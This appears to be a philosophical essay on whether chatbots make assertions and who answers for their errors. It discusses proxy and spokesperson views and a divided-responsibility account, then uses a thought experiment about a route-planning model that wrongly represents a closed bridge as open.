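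Some philosophers treat chatbots as **proxies** and hold people, rather than the chatbots, answerable for what they say. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. Williams and Bayne reply that in most conversations with a chatbot nobody has the father's role, because no one at the company decided what the chatbot would say. The idea works better for a police department that uses a system to issue fines and endorses whatever it issues.

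Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem. Someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so she needs all the capacities of an ordinary speaker. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is not much like the script reader, and treating it as a spokesperson raises every question about its mind again.

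Leighton divides responsibility without relying on proxies. Developers are responsible for the training data and objectives, the companies that deploy a model for where and with what safeguards they use it, and users for what they check before relying on it. This seems sensible, but it may leave out the commitments involved in speech. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that these hold between particular speakers. If a person tells a traveler that a museum is closed, she can ask him how he knows. If a chatbot tells her, she may be able to complain to the company, but nobody there held a view about the museum.

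An obvious objection is that this moves the norm from the model to the people who decide what it is for, score it, and take the blame. On this view, "the chatbot should tell the truth" is just shorthand for saying that its makers owe their customers a reliable product, as a thermometer manufacturer does.

One reply is that judging a model's answer is different from judging the people who made the model. Even if a company trains and tests its model carefully, the model may name Sydney as Australia's capital, and that answer is wrong although nobody has done anything wrong. A careless company's model may correctly name Canberra. But the objector can accept this, because a carefully made thermometer can also be wrong, and the standard we judge it by still comes from us.

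A better reply is to look for an error that would remain if people gave the model a different job. Suppose a model that plans delivery routes has a state that represents a bridge as open when it is closed. The model relies on this state for many purposes, and would give it up if shown a photograph of the barriers. The company then decides to use the model only to write soothing bedtime stories, and does not retrain it. The model can now do its job well by writing a story about driving across the bridge. But if training kept states of this kind because they were usually right, the state is still wrong, because the bridge is closed and the company's decision did not change what the state is for. The error is the model's, though people may be the only ones who can answer for it, as parents answer for a toddler.
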